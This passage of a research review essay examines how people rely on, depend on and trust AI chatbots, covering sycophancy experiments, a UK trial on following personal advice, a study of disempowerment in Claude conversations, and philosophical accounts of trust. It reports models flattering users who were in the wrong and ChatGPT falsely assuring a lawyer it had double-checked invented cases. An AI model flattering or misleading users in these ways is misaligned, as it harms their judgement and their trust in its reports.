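Some of the reliance that Marcoccia and colleagues observed may have been appropriate by Guo and colleagues' measure, which is based on what people could have known. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That argument holds only with hindsight, since participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and they got no feedback. People who have found chatbots reliable on simple facts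 could reasonably expect them to know the colour of a football shirt. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

Because the study included no correct advice for comparison, it also can't show whether a fluent answer is a mere cue in the strict sense. For the same reason, the higher accuracy when money was at stake doesn't show better judgement, and neither did the drop in trust in the study of the verification button.

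The drop in "I don't know" answers is still a worry, even if the confidence behind it was reasonable. A tenant who knows she doesn't know the deadline will probably look it up, but she has no obvious reason to if a chatbot has given her a wrong date.

### Agreement with the user

People also respond to whether an answer agrees with them, which can be reasonable. Suppose the tenant is 80% sure that her landlord is in the wrong, and asks an adviser who is right 80% of the time and doesn't know what she thinks. The chance that she is right rises to 94% if the adviser agrees and falls to 50% if the adviser disagrees. But if the adviser agrees with everybody, agreement is no evidence that she is right, and she should remain 80% sure.

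Approval from a sycophantic model is weak evidence that the user is right, because the model also approves of many users who are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Even if the models sided with every writer who was in the right, their approval would raise a writer's chance of being right only to 66% if it had been 50% beforehand.

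The Decoder describes one of the study's examples, from someone who had left a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit was that a park without bins expects visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure seems to be in percentage points, because it matches the average of the results for three sets of prompts: 48 for ordinary requests for advice, 51 for the Reddit posts and 47 for statements about harmful actions. On the ordinary requests, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time. These rates exclude replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the user's actions, so for a typical model they cover about 885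 of the 3,027 replies to ordinary requests.

The human baseline has drawn criticism. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a letter to *Science*, called sycophancy a predictable result of training models on what users prefer, but questioned the study's methods. According to the blog *Simanaitis Says* (2026), Meng's questions included whether highly rated online comments and expert responses were the right comparison. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues had already noted that its human replies came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. Friends would probably give gentler replies than either group.

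The baseline for the Reddit posts is weaker still. It is 0% because the researchers kept only posts where the community had ruled against the poster, though some individuals may have sided with the poster. In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. The original study also got similar results using judgements from online workers instead of Reddit users.

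This dispute is about how sycophantic the models are, and has much less bearing on how sycophancy affects people. Cheng and colleagues tested those effects in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows how endorsing replies changed people's ratings on seven-point scales, compared with critical ones.

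| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read an endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read criticism. In the first experiment, a warm style did not change people's beliefs or their willingness to make amends. In the second, people thought less of a reply if they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

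People who got endorsements rated the replies as better and trusted the AI more, by 6% to 9% in the first and third experiments. They were also 13% more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this willingness, which was rated once after a single session and so doesn't show a lasting pattern of dependence. Some participants described the agreeable model as "objective" or "fair".

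The experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The critical model may have made people more apologetic than they would have been without any advice. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, but a group that got no advice would have avoided that problem.

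The experiments also don't compare deserved endorsement with undeserved endorsement. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had always judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live chats, nobody judged who was right, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. To find out whether people treat endorsement as a mere cue, researchers would need to include people who were in the right and test whether endorsement persuaded them more than it persuaded people in the wrong.

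Criticism may have a corresponding effect on reliance. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in September 2026 that people discount an AI that disagrees with them. Some discounting is reasonable. In the example of the 80% adviser, where the tenant is also 80% likely to be right, the advice is 94% likely to be right when it matches her view and only 50% likely when it doesn't. Discounting becomes a mistake when she gives the adviser's disagreement no weight, or when she was less than 80% likely to be right.

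### How a model should phrase advice

The strongest case is for putting something people can check next to the claim it supports. For the tenant, the model would quote the relevant sentence from the government page as well as link to it, since most people won't open the link. No experiment described here compared a quoted sentence with a link alone, but the low click rates suggest that quoting would help, provided the model quotes accurately.

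Hedges should appear where the model is more likely to be wrong, and should specify what is uncertain. A tenant who reads "I'm not sure whether the deadline is 14 or 30 days where you live" knows what to look up. Microsoft includes first-person expressions of uncertainty in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that developers should test them with their own users. Those tests would have to include both right and wrong answers.

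When a model doesn't have the answer, it should probably say so without offering a guess. A guess followed by a disclaimer still gives people an answer to adopt. The film experiments suggest that having such an answer is enough to stop many people from admitting they don't know, but the experiments didn't test whether people are more willing to say "I don't know" after a model has said it.

In personal disputes, it is hard to disagree with users in a way they will listen to. The sycophantic replies in the study by Cheng and colleagues mentioned the other person less often. A model could describe how the quarrel may have looked to the other person and leave the verdict to the user, which might be easier to accept than "you were wrong". But people tended to take neutral replies as approval, so if a reply is too tactful, users may think it endorses the behavior it was supposed to question.

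Developers can't settle these questions with satisfaction scores. People preferred the model that endorsed them, and disliked the highlighting that made them accept bad advice less often. Developers who choose wording by user ratings, or train models on those ratings, are likely to get answers that agree with users more and show less uncertainty.

The existing experiments also leave open how people respond to advice in everyday use. Theta was wrong half the time and the film adviser nearly always, while someone who uses a current chatbot for everyday questions may go weeks without noticing a mistake. That person might stop reading hedges, or might take a rare one more seriously. GPT-4o could give two population figures that refuted its own answer, but a stronger model will probably make fewer mistakes of that kind, so its remaining errors will be harder to spot from the text. Finally, most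 participants saw between two and eight answers in a single session. People who read an answer more carefully because of a disclaimer at first may stop reading disclaimers after months of use.

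## Acting on personal advice and coming to depend on it

Most of the experiments described so far ended when people gave their final answer. A tenant who accepts a chatbot's advice to write to her landlord may put it off or change her mind. Researchers have to contact people again later to find out what they did with the advice.

### Two to three weeks after the conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults each chose a subject (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups.

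In eight of the groups, people spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o. Each of these groups had a different combination of instructions for the model, which varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific or general advice, and whether they included personal information, such as the person's age and answers to the 16 questions. The ninth group, the control, talked to the model about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

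| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
| --- | --- |
| Hobbies or interests (control) | 59.5% |
| Personal problem, all eight groups | 75.6% |
| Personal problem, model without personal information | 73.6% |
| Personal problem, model with personal information | 77.7% |

Personal information had a small effect, plausibly between 0.2 and 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest the effect could be larger for commercial chatbots that remember hundreds of conversations, which seems likely but needs testing. The other two changes to the instructions had no detectable effect on how many people followed the advice.

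The 16-point gap between the control group and the rest is hard to interpret because the hobby conversations contained fewer suggestions, so people in the control group had less advice to follow. The trial also doesn't show what anyone would have done without advice. Someone whom GPT-4o told to see a doctor about a sore knee might already have booked the appointment. The 75.6% is more like the agreement fraction than the switch fraction, because it includes people who would have done the same thing anyway. But the advice probably did change what some people did, since people who found it surprising were more likely to follow it and are less likely to have been planning it already.

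### Whether people ignored the stakes

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. They had GPT-4o pick out the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rate how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. People were about as likely to report following high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% reported following even the highest-stakes advice.

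There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion. The estimate suggested that people followed high-stakes advice less often, and its plausible range only just included zero. Most people had also brought fairly low-stakes problems, so the trial had little data on serious ones. And people were most likely to follow advice on problems of intermediate severity and least likely on the most severe, though 62% of those with the most severe problems still said they had followed it.

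The two measures may also refer to different advice. The model rated the stakes of one suggestion, while people reported on the advice in general. If GPT-4o told someone to leave her job and update her CV, she could report following the advice after only updating her CV.

A more basic problem is that the advice was mostly sound. A second model screened every message, and the system replaced any flagged as harmful before the participant saw it. Luettgau and colleagues later reviewed the flagged messages and found that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. These figures are approximate, because the professionals whose ratings trained the screening model often disagreed about what was harmful. But if nearly all the advice was reasonable, people had good reason to follow it when the stakes were high, such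 as when it told them to get a lump examined.

Higher stakes make advice more worth checking, but not more likely to be wrong. The trial didn't record whether participants checked the advice, so someone who followed a chatbot's suggestion after a doctor said it was sensible would count the same as someone who followed it without a second thought. The steady rate of following could therefore reflect either careful or careless behaviour.

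Luettgau and colleagues argue that developers should provide safeguards instead of relying on users' discretion. They are probably right, since people seem to act on most of the advice they get. But the trial can't show whether people would also act on bad advice, because the screening kept such advice from reaching participants.

### Whether the advice made people feel better

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety and sleep, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower, relative to their starting point, than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety during the study, and there was no sign that personal advice made this more or less common.

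People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. But this was equally true in the control group, where the advice was about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether discussing a problem with one is better than not discussing it at all. Well-being is also a poor measure of whether some advice helped. A tenant who gets £300 back has benefited even if she sleeps no better, and someone looking for a new job may not have found one after three weeks.

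### When reliance becomes dependence

Dependence is a lasting pattern of substituting the model's judgement for one's own. Over-reliance is relying on the model in a particular case where doing so is unwarranted. A person can therefore be dependent without ever over-relying, if each act of reliance is warranted.

Over-reliance and dependence can occur separately. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about every problem with her housing, money and job for three years. It is right 90% of the time, she would have been right 70% of the time, and she can't tell which answers are wrong. By Guo and colleagues' measure, she should follow it every time, so doing so isn't over-reliance. But if she no longer forms her own view before asking, she has become dependent. Her neighbour over-relies without being dependent when he uses a chatbot once, accepts a deadline that contradicts the letter in his hand,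 and loses his claim.

Decisions to rely on a model can each be sound and still add up to a harmful habit. Suppose the chatbot gets ten of every 100 answers wrong, and the tenant can at first spot and correct four of them, which leaves her with 94 right answers. If she loses that ability through lack of practice, she will have 90. She is still better off than she was on her own, but if the chatbot is unavailable, she may do much worse than she did before she started using it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which people who lose skills also become worse at judging how far to trust the model.

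### Handing over judgement in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases of people handing over their judgement. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when the paper came out. The team considers a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, a tenant who cares about staying on good terms with her landlord might send a hostile letter because a chatbot drafted it. Even if everything in the letter is true, sending it doesn't fit her values.

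A transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards, so the researchers mostly used an automated tool to rate conversations for their potential to disempower people. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Severe cases were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle.

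Some of the conversations looked a lot like dependence. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, some users had Claude write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. They kept returning with requests such as "give me the script", and appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. Others asked for permission to make basic decisions and told Claude "you know better than me". Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and said things such as "it wasn't me".

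These conversations don't show how common dependence is. The researchers could only examine each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone came back the next day with another request. The rates are also per conversation, not per person, so one heavily dependent person could account for hundreds of conversations, most of which might look harmless on their own.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had submitted feedback. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to a model that endorsed what they had done. Ratings given at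 the time are therefore a poor way to detect a habit that people may later regret.

### A working day without the model

De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, asked 119 software professionals from 17 countries to imagine arriving at work and finding they had no language model. Forty-five said they would be slower or less efficient, or would have to make more effort, while 35 expected little or no effect. One of the 35 said they would just switch to Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

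The researchers treat the first kind of answer as a sign of dependence, which they define as making a technology part of one's routine because it is useful. By that definition, a carpenter depends on an electric saw. Working more slowly without the model doesn't show that it has replaced anyone's judgement, and most of the professionals said they wouldn't deploy its code without human review.

Another 19 gave answers that the researchers associate with over-reliance, including one who said "I would wait until the LLM was available again". This sounds more like dependence, because someone can wait for a model without trusting it too much. About half of the sample said they often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues. People who do this may lose the habit of working out problems with others, even if they check every line of code.

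The survey also included ten questions based on research into addiction. On most of them, more than half of participants chose "often" or "very often", and many said they felt restless when they couldn't use a model. The researchers still conclude that signs of addiction were marginal, because few people mentioned such feelings when they described a day without one. But the researchers had asked how such a day would affect their daily tasks, so people had little reason to mention feelings. It is also unclear whether the restlessness is a sign of addiction or just annoyance at a tool being unavailable.

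De Souza Santos and colleagues didn't set out to estimate how common these behaviours are, and their sample doesn't represent the profession. The participants were also predicting how they would cope, and people who have lost a skill may not know it until they need it. Programmers can run the code, so they may notice mistakes sooner than people who ask for personal advice.

### How strong the evidence on lost skill is

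None of these three studies measured skill. Luettgau and colleagues followed the same people, but only for a few weeks after a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues' data covered about a year but didn't track individuals. In the survey of software professionals, each person responded once. Together, the studies show that some people hand over decisions and that many expect to work more slowly without a model, but they don't show that anyone's judgement has got worse.

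Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on loss of skill in problem-solving, civic engagement and healthcare. They also describe randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a model's help produced less varied ideas, even after they stopped using it, though this doesn't necessarily mean they lost skill.

A direct test would measure how well people make decisions on their own, give a randomly chosen half of them a chatbot for six months, and then test everyone again without it. For the tenant, the test might be to read an unfamiliar tenancy agreement and decide what to do about it. If the chatbot group got worse, or improved less than the other group, that would be good evidence that they had lost skill or failed to develop it. The researchers should also test people with the chatbot, to see whether they still notice its mistakes.

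Losing some skills would matter more than losing others. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish narrow deskilling, such as becoming slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators, from broad deskilling, which affects connected abilities such as reasoning, writing and judgement. They consider broad deskilling worse because language models are less reliable in these areas than calculators are at arithmetic, and because people need these abilities to evaluate everything else. Better models will weaken the first reason but not the second, since people who can't judge advice have no way to notice if it gets worse.

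### Which kinds of dependence are acceptable

Sharma and colleagues judge lost skills and deference by whether they lead to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect the person's own values. So they don't count every lost skill as a harm. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have GPS, but this hasn't made them less able to see the world accurately or act on their values. The researchers also don't object to all deference, since adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them.

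Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in January 2026 and uses it to train its models. The document sets a standard for reliance on Claude: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". One of its examples is a person who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

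OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" where this was safe and feasible. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026, and organised the new version around five values, including human agency, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". This is a more demanding aim than leaving people free to choose, because people can have that freedom and still become worse at making choices.

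The new Spec also covers reflection, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a user may come to regret an angry email, the model can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect". But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should therefore not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

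This exposes a difficulty with the standard in *Claude's Constitution*, because what a person "would endorse on reflection" is also something the model has to predict. The two documents are compatible if the model uses that prediction only to decide whether to raise the subject. If it refuses requested help because of the prediction, it is making the decision for the person.

### A user who wants to delegate everything

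Suppose the tenant concludes, after careful thought, that her life goes better when she follows a chatbot's advice. She asks it which flat to rent, which job to take and whether to leave her partner, and she does whatever it recommends. Her own decisions have often gone badly, and since she began delegating she has had more money and fewer arguments. If a friend objects, she replies that plenty of people leave their investments to an adviser.

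On reflection, she endorses her dependence, so it seems acceptable by the standard in *Claude's Constitution*. There is a good case for this conclusion, because it is her life and a chatbot that refused to help until she had made up her own mind would put its idea of a good life ahead of hers. But there are three reasons to be less sure.

The chatbot may have shaped her approval of relying on it. If she has consulted it about everything for a year, she may also have asked it whether to keep doing so. Her approval would be better evidence if she had spent some time without the chatbot, or had discussed her reliance on it with people who know her.

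A tenant who asks a chatbot which of two flats costs less to heat can judge the advice by her own aim of saving money. When she asks whether to leave her partner, the answer depends on what she wants from a relationship. If she lets the chatbot decide that too, she no longer has a standard of her own by which its advice could be wrong. Sharma and colleagues call such a value judgement inauthentic. Someone who joins a religious order also lets others decide how to live, but usually knows what the order stands for and chooses it for that reason, whereas the tenant may have little idea what the chatbot's advice favours.

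Third, she may become unable to stop. If delegating decisions weakens her judgement, making them herself again will get harder each year, and her endorsement of delegating will mean less once she has no workable alternative.

The standard can cover this case, but only with added conditions that the sentence in *Claude's Constitution* doesn't include. The person should understand what she is handing over, be able to reconsider it away from the chatbot, and be able to stop without great hardship. If the tenant meets these conditions, the chatbot should help her. It can still ask what she wants before advising her about her partner, because good advice depends on the answer.

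Researchers could also use the standard to study dependence. One question in the survey of software professionals came close to this by asking how often people had planned to rely less on language models but failed to follow through. Many answered "often" or "very often". Someone who often fails this way has a habit they don't endorse, even if it makes them more productive. A better study would ask people to go without a chatbot for a few weeks and then decide how they want to use it. Researchers could check months later whether they had kept to that decision.

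## Whether a language model can be trusted or only relied on

Experimenters and philosophers both contrast trust with reliance, but they mean different things by "reliance". Experimenters mean behaviour, such as a tenant sending the letter a chatbot recommended. A philosopher who describes the tenant as "merely relying" on the chatbot is talking about the tenant's attitude, which is that of counting on the chatbot to be right but without something that trust would include.

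Experimenters and philosophers can describe the same person's trust differently. Suppose a tenant's brother admires a chatbot but follows the family solicitor's advice instead. An experimenter would say he trusts the chatbot without relying on it. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat trust as a kind of reliance with something added. On that view, the brother thinks the chatbot deserves trust but hasn't yet trusted it with anything.

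### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance by how it makes sense to react when the other party fails. Someone who merely relied can only be disappointed, but trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates this with a colleague who walks past your door at five to noon every day, which you start using as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, you may be late, but you have no complaint. You would have one if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't.

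Being wronged is different from not getting what you wanted. Hinchman points out in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that people can do exactly what you trusted them to do and still betray you, for example if they did it only because someone forced them. A solicitor who files a tenant's claim on time only because her boss caught her about to drop it has betrayed the tenant's trust, though the tenant loses nothing. It is hard to see how a chatbot that gives the tenant the right deadline by luck could wrong her that way.

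### Goodwill and commitment

Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Baier, in *Trust*, described trust as including a usually implicit belief in the other person's goodwill and competence. Karen Jones put optimism about the other person's goodwill at the centre of trust, and later argued that trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. Onora O'Neill challenged the goodwill view by arguing that you may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting her to feel any goodwill towards you.

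On Katherine Hawley's account, you trust people when you take them to have a commitment and rely on them to keep it, whatever their motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. Colleagues might come to count on the leftovers, but nobody has promised them any, so they can't complain of betrayal when there are none.

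A chatbot can produce text that suggests goodwill and commitment, such as "I'm on your side" or "I'll make sure we get this right". Such phrases matter on Baier's account only if the model wishes the user well, and on Hawley's only if it can take on a commitment rather than just produce the words people use to make one. Whether it can do either depends on whether it has anything like a mind. The most direct recent argument against trusting models starts from that question.

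### The argument from belief

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI fails as an object of trust whether we treat it as a person or as a device. His argument about treating it as a person runs as follows:

1. An informant is worthy of interpersonal trust only if it presents information that it believes to be true.
2. A generative model doesn't understand the text it produces, so it can't believe any of it.
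3. So a generative model is not the kind of thing that could be worthy of interpersonal trust.

Pritchard first shows that trusting a person takes more than having good reason to rely on them. If you know that your tax adviser is careless but that his boss regularly checks his work, you have good reason to rely on him even though you don't trust him.

To support premise 1, Pritchard borrows an example from Jennifer Lackey. A creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution very well because it is her job, but secretly doesn't believe it. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. But Pritchard thinks that a pupil who gave up creationism because of her lessons, and then learned that she didn't believe them, would feel betrayed. He considers an informant's belief in what they say a minimal requirement for trust. We usually want more from an informant, such as correcting our misunderstandings,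 which a car salesman may fail to do without ever saying anything false.

Premise 2 rests on how models work. They learn to imitate human reasoning from enormous amounts of human text, and Pritchard holds that imitating reasoning is not the same as doing it. On this view, a model is more like a thermometer than a liar, because it has no beliefs that it could have reported honestly.

### Does an informant need beliefs, and does a model have any?

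The teacher example may not establish premise 1. The pupil might feel betrayed because the teacher hides that she believes the opposite of what she teaches. A chatbot has no secret contrary opinion about deposits. A closer comparison is a teacher who has no view on evolution and tells the class at the start that she will explain what biologists think. Her pupils would have little reason to feel betrayed. Pritchard could reply that this second teacher meets his condition because she believes her account of what biologists think, whereas a model doesn't believe even that.

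That reply depends more on premise 2, which is contested. Knowing that a model was trained to predict text doesn't tell us what it learned in order to predict well. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on written records of Othello games. They found compelling evidence that the model internally represented the state of the board when it suggested a move. Magnus answers that an ordinary chatbot learns from talk about everything, including the history of the game and Shakespeare's *Othello*, so any model it has of a board is embedded in a model of discourse. This may explain why a chatbot sometimes suggests illegal moves, but it doesn't show that the chatbot represents only words.

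Functionalists hold that a belief is any state that plays the role of a belief, such as responding to evidence, supporting inferences and guiding action. Suppose a chatbot drafts the tenant's letter with a 30-day deadline, opens the government's page, finds that the limit is 14 days and corrects the letter. By the functionalist standard, it seems to have something like a belief about the deadline. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that functionalism allows AI systems to have mental states, and that Cappelen and Dever are optimistic that present-day systems have them. Bell presumes that current systems have none, but accepts that evidence could overturn this. That seems a better way to hold premise 2 than Pritchard's, since he thinks the mechanism has settled the matter.

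Even if a model had beliefs, it would still need goodwill to be trustworthy in Baier's sense, or the capacity to keep a commitment to be trustworthy in Hawley's.

The argument from belief also makes little practical difference to the tenant. The audited tax adviser isn't worthy of trust, yet his client is right to rely on him. Magnus gives the example of a shop's website that lists a product as out of stock. The website has no beliefs, but people can rely on it for ordinary purposes. Bell proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. The tenant could then ask what she would ask about a human expert, such as when to defer and how to choose between two experts who disagree, while watching for differences that would make the comparison misleading.

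### The argument from safety

Pritchard's argument about devices matters more for her decision, because it concerns reliance itself:

1. Relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur.
2. A high success rate doesn't guarantee safety.
3. Generative models are usually right, but they could easily be wrong.
4. So generative models are not trustworthy even as objects.

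To support premise 2, he imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. The parachute is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. Trusting a person also involves relying on them, so the argument counts against interpersonal trust in models too.

Pritchard adds that knowledge requires safety. You can't know that your lottery ticket has lost just by thinking about the odds, even though you would almost certainly be right. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, because the paper takes great care to print the right numbers. So if the tenant believes in a 14-day deadline only because a chatbot gave it, she doesn't know it, even if it is correct. She may know it if she has checked it independently.

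The parachute example is a poor test of premise 2, because a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse the parachute. A better test would separate safety from reliability by comparing a parachute that always seems about to fail but fails once in ten million jumps with a solid-looking one that fails once in a thousand. Anyone who knew the rates would be foolish to choose the second. If Pritchard replies that nothing so fragile could fail so rarely, then a very low failure rate is evidence of safety, and the dispute is only about how low the rate is.

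He also argues that parachutes have a reserve to make failure less easy, not because the main parachute is unreliable. But a reserve makes failure less likely too. If each parachute fails once in a hundred jumps and the failures are unrelated, both fail about once in ten thousand jumps.

The lottery example is more persuasive, but it is about knowledge. The tenant can reasonably send a letter without knowing that the chatbot is right, as long as a mistake is unlikely enough given the harm it could do. So the argument from safety is a stronger reason for her not to claim knowledge on a chatbot's word alone than it is for her not to act on that word.

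### Whether current models could easily be wrong

Premise 3 is a claim about how models behave, and Pritchard's evidence for it comes from work published between 2019 and 2025. He cites models that invent sources, and image systems that describe one picture correctly but fail on another that looks the same to a human viewer. He takes such errors to show indifference to truth. A confused expert is trying to be accurate, unlike a model. A deceiver would defend the falsehood, but a model usually withdraws a false statement as soon as someone challenges it.

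That last point is weak evidence. People who misremember a date also withdraw it when someone corrects them, and that doesn't mean they were indifferent to the truth. Models also don't always withdraw a claim when questioned. Magnus reports that two American lawyers were fined in 2023 after citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked.

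Current models are more accurate, but Pritchard's argument allows for a high success rate, so a high score doesn't refute it. A better test is whether a right answer stays the same after small changes, such as repeating or rewording the question. The "epistemic warrant" tests by Vardi and Sedoc come close to this. Better models gave more stable answers, but even GPT-5.6 Sol changed a quarter of its recommendations when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. The questions had no readily verifiable answers, though, so a model is probably more consistent on something like a published deadline.

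Safety also depends on what counts as the source. "Generative AI" includes a small model answering from memory and a large one that looks up the rule and quotes it. The term also covers answers on every subject, though a model might be safe on what "ordinary wear" means and unsafe on local deadlines. Likewise, a solicitor who is a safe source on tenancy law may be an unsafe one on pensions.

Another reply is that a product could be safe even if the model inside it isn't. In the newspaper example, a reporter can easily mistype a lottery number, but the paper is a safe source because other people check the page before it goes out. A chatbot could be safe in the same way if a second system compared every claim with the cited page before the user saw the answer. Pritchard accepts that developers might fix the problem and make AI trustworthy as an object. He gives no error rates for the models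 of 2026, with or without such checks, so his conclusion about them is unproven. The opposite conclusion is also unproven, and a user who has seen only that a chatbot is usually right can't tell which is true.

### Why the usual ways of vetting a source fail

A chatbot could be a safe source on rental deposits even if a tenant has no way to tell. Magnus examines five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online and argues that chatbots interfere with all of them.

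| What people go by | Why it normally works | What goes wrong with a chatbot, according to Magnus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | An established source has earned its standing | A chatbot has no concern for truth, so it can't be an authority |
| Style | People who write like experts have usually learned some of the subject | A model can write like an expert without getting the content right |
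| Plausibility | Absurd claims are usually false, and a sincere, plausible claim is often true | Readers can still reject absurd claims, but a model doesn't mark off guesses from assertions |
| Known answers | A source that is right about what you know is probably right about the rest | A chatbot's reliability may run out exactly where your knowledge does |
| Agreement | Several sources are unlikely to make the same mistake | Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one |

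Magnus used the method of known answers to test ChatGPT on a little-discussed idea in the philosophy of science, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. ChatGPT could explain a closely related and much better-known argument well, and then get the thesis badly wrong. In one exchange it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone could tell was wrong from the thesis's name. Other wrong answers named the right people and sounded plausible, so they would have misled a reader who had tested ChatGPT on the better-known argument.

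These examples date from 2023, and part of the problem has since eased. When a chatbot links to a government page, the tenant can judge the page's authority instead of the chatbot's. A model that hedged mainly where it was likely to be wrong would also restore some of the difference between an assertion and a guess. But style is an even worse guide than it was, since all the answers are now well written. Agreement among AIs is still risky because people give it so much weight, as Tsuchiya and Baba found when three AIs all disagreed with a participant's first answer.

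Magnus concludes that anyone who trusts a chatbot should be able to explain why, and that familiar methods don't provide that explanation. Magnus doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never be trusted, since other methods, or combinations of the familiar ones, may work.

### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen accepts that trust in people may involve goodwill or commitment, but argues that we can also trust objects, in a different sense. To trust something in this sense is "to have an attitude of not questioning" that it will do its job. We are disposed to accept immediately that it will work and to set aside doubts about it. Strong enough evidence can still overcome this attitude.

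Nguyen once had a head-on collision with a driver who had lost control. Afterwards, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions, but had lost the unquestioning attitude towards them and couldn't stop worrying about them. People who have lived through an earthquake similarly keep relying on the ground, but some describe feeling betrayed by it.

Nguyen explains how an object could betray someone by comparing it to a failing memory. Memory can't make promises, but we build our thinking around it, and its failure feels like losing part of ourselves. Phones and search engines can become part of how we think in the same way. On this account, the tenant who sends a letter while doubting every line merely relies on the chatbot, but she trusts it if, a year later, she reads its answers as unquestioningly as her own diary.

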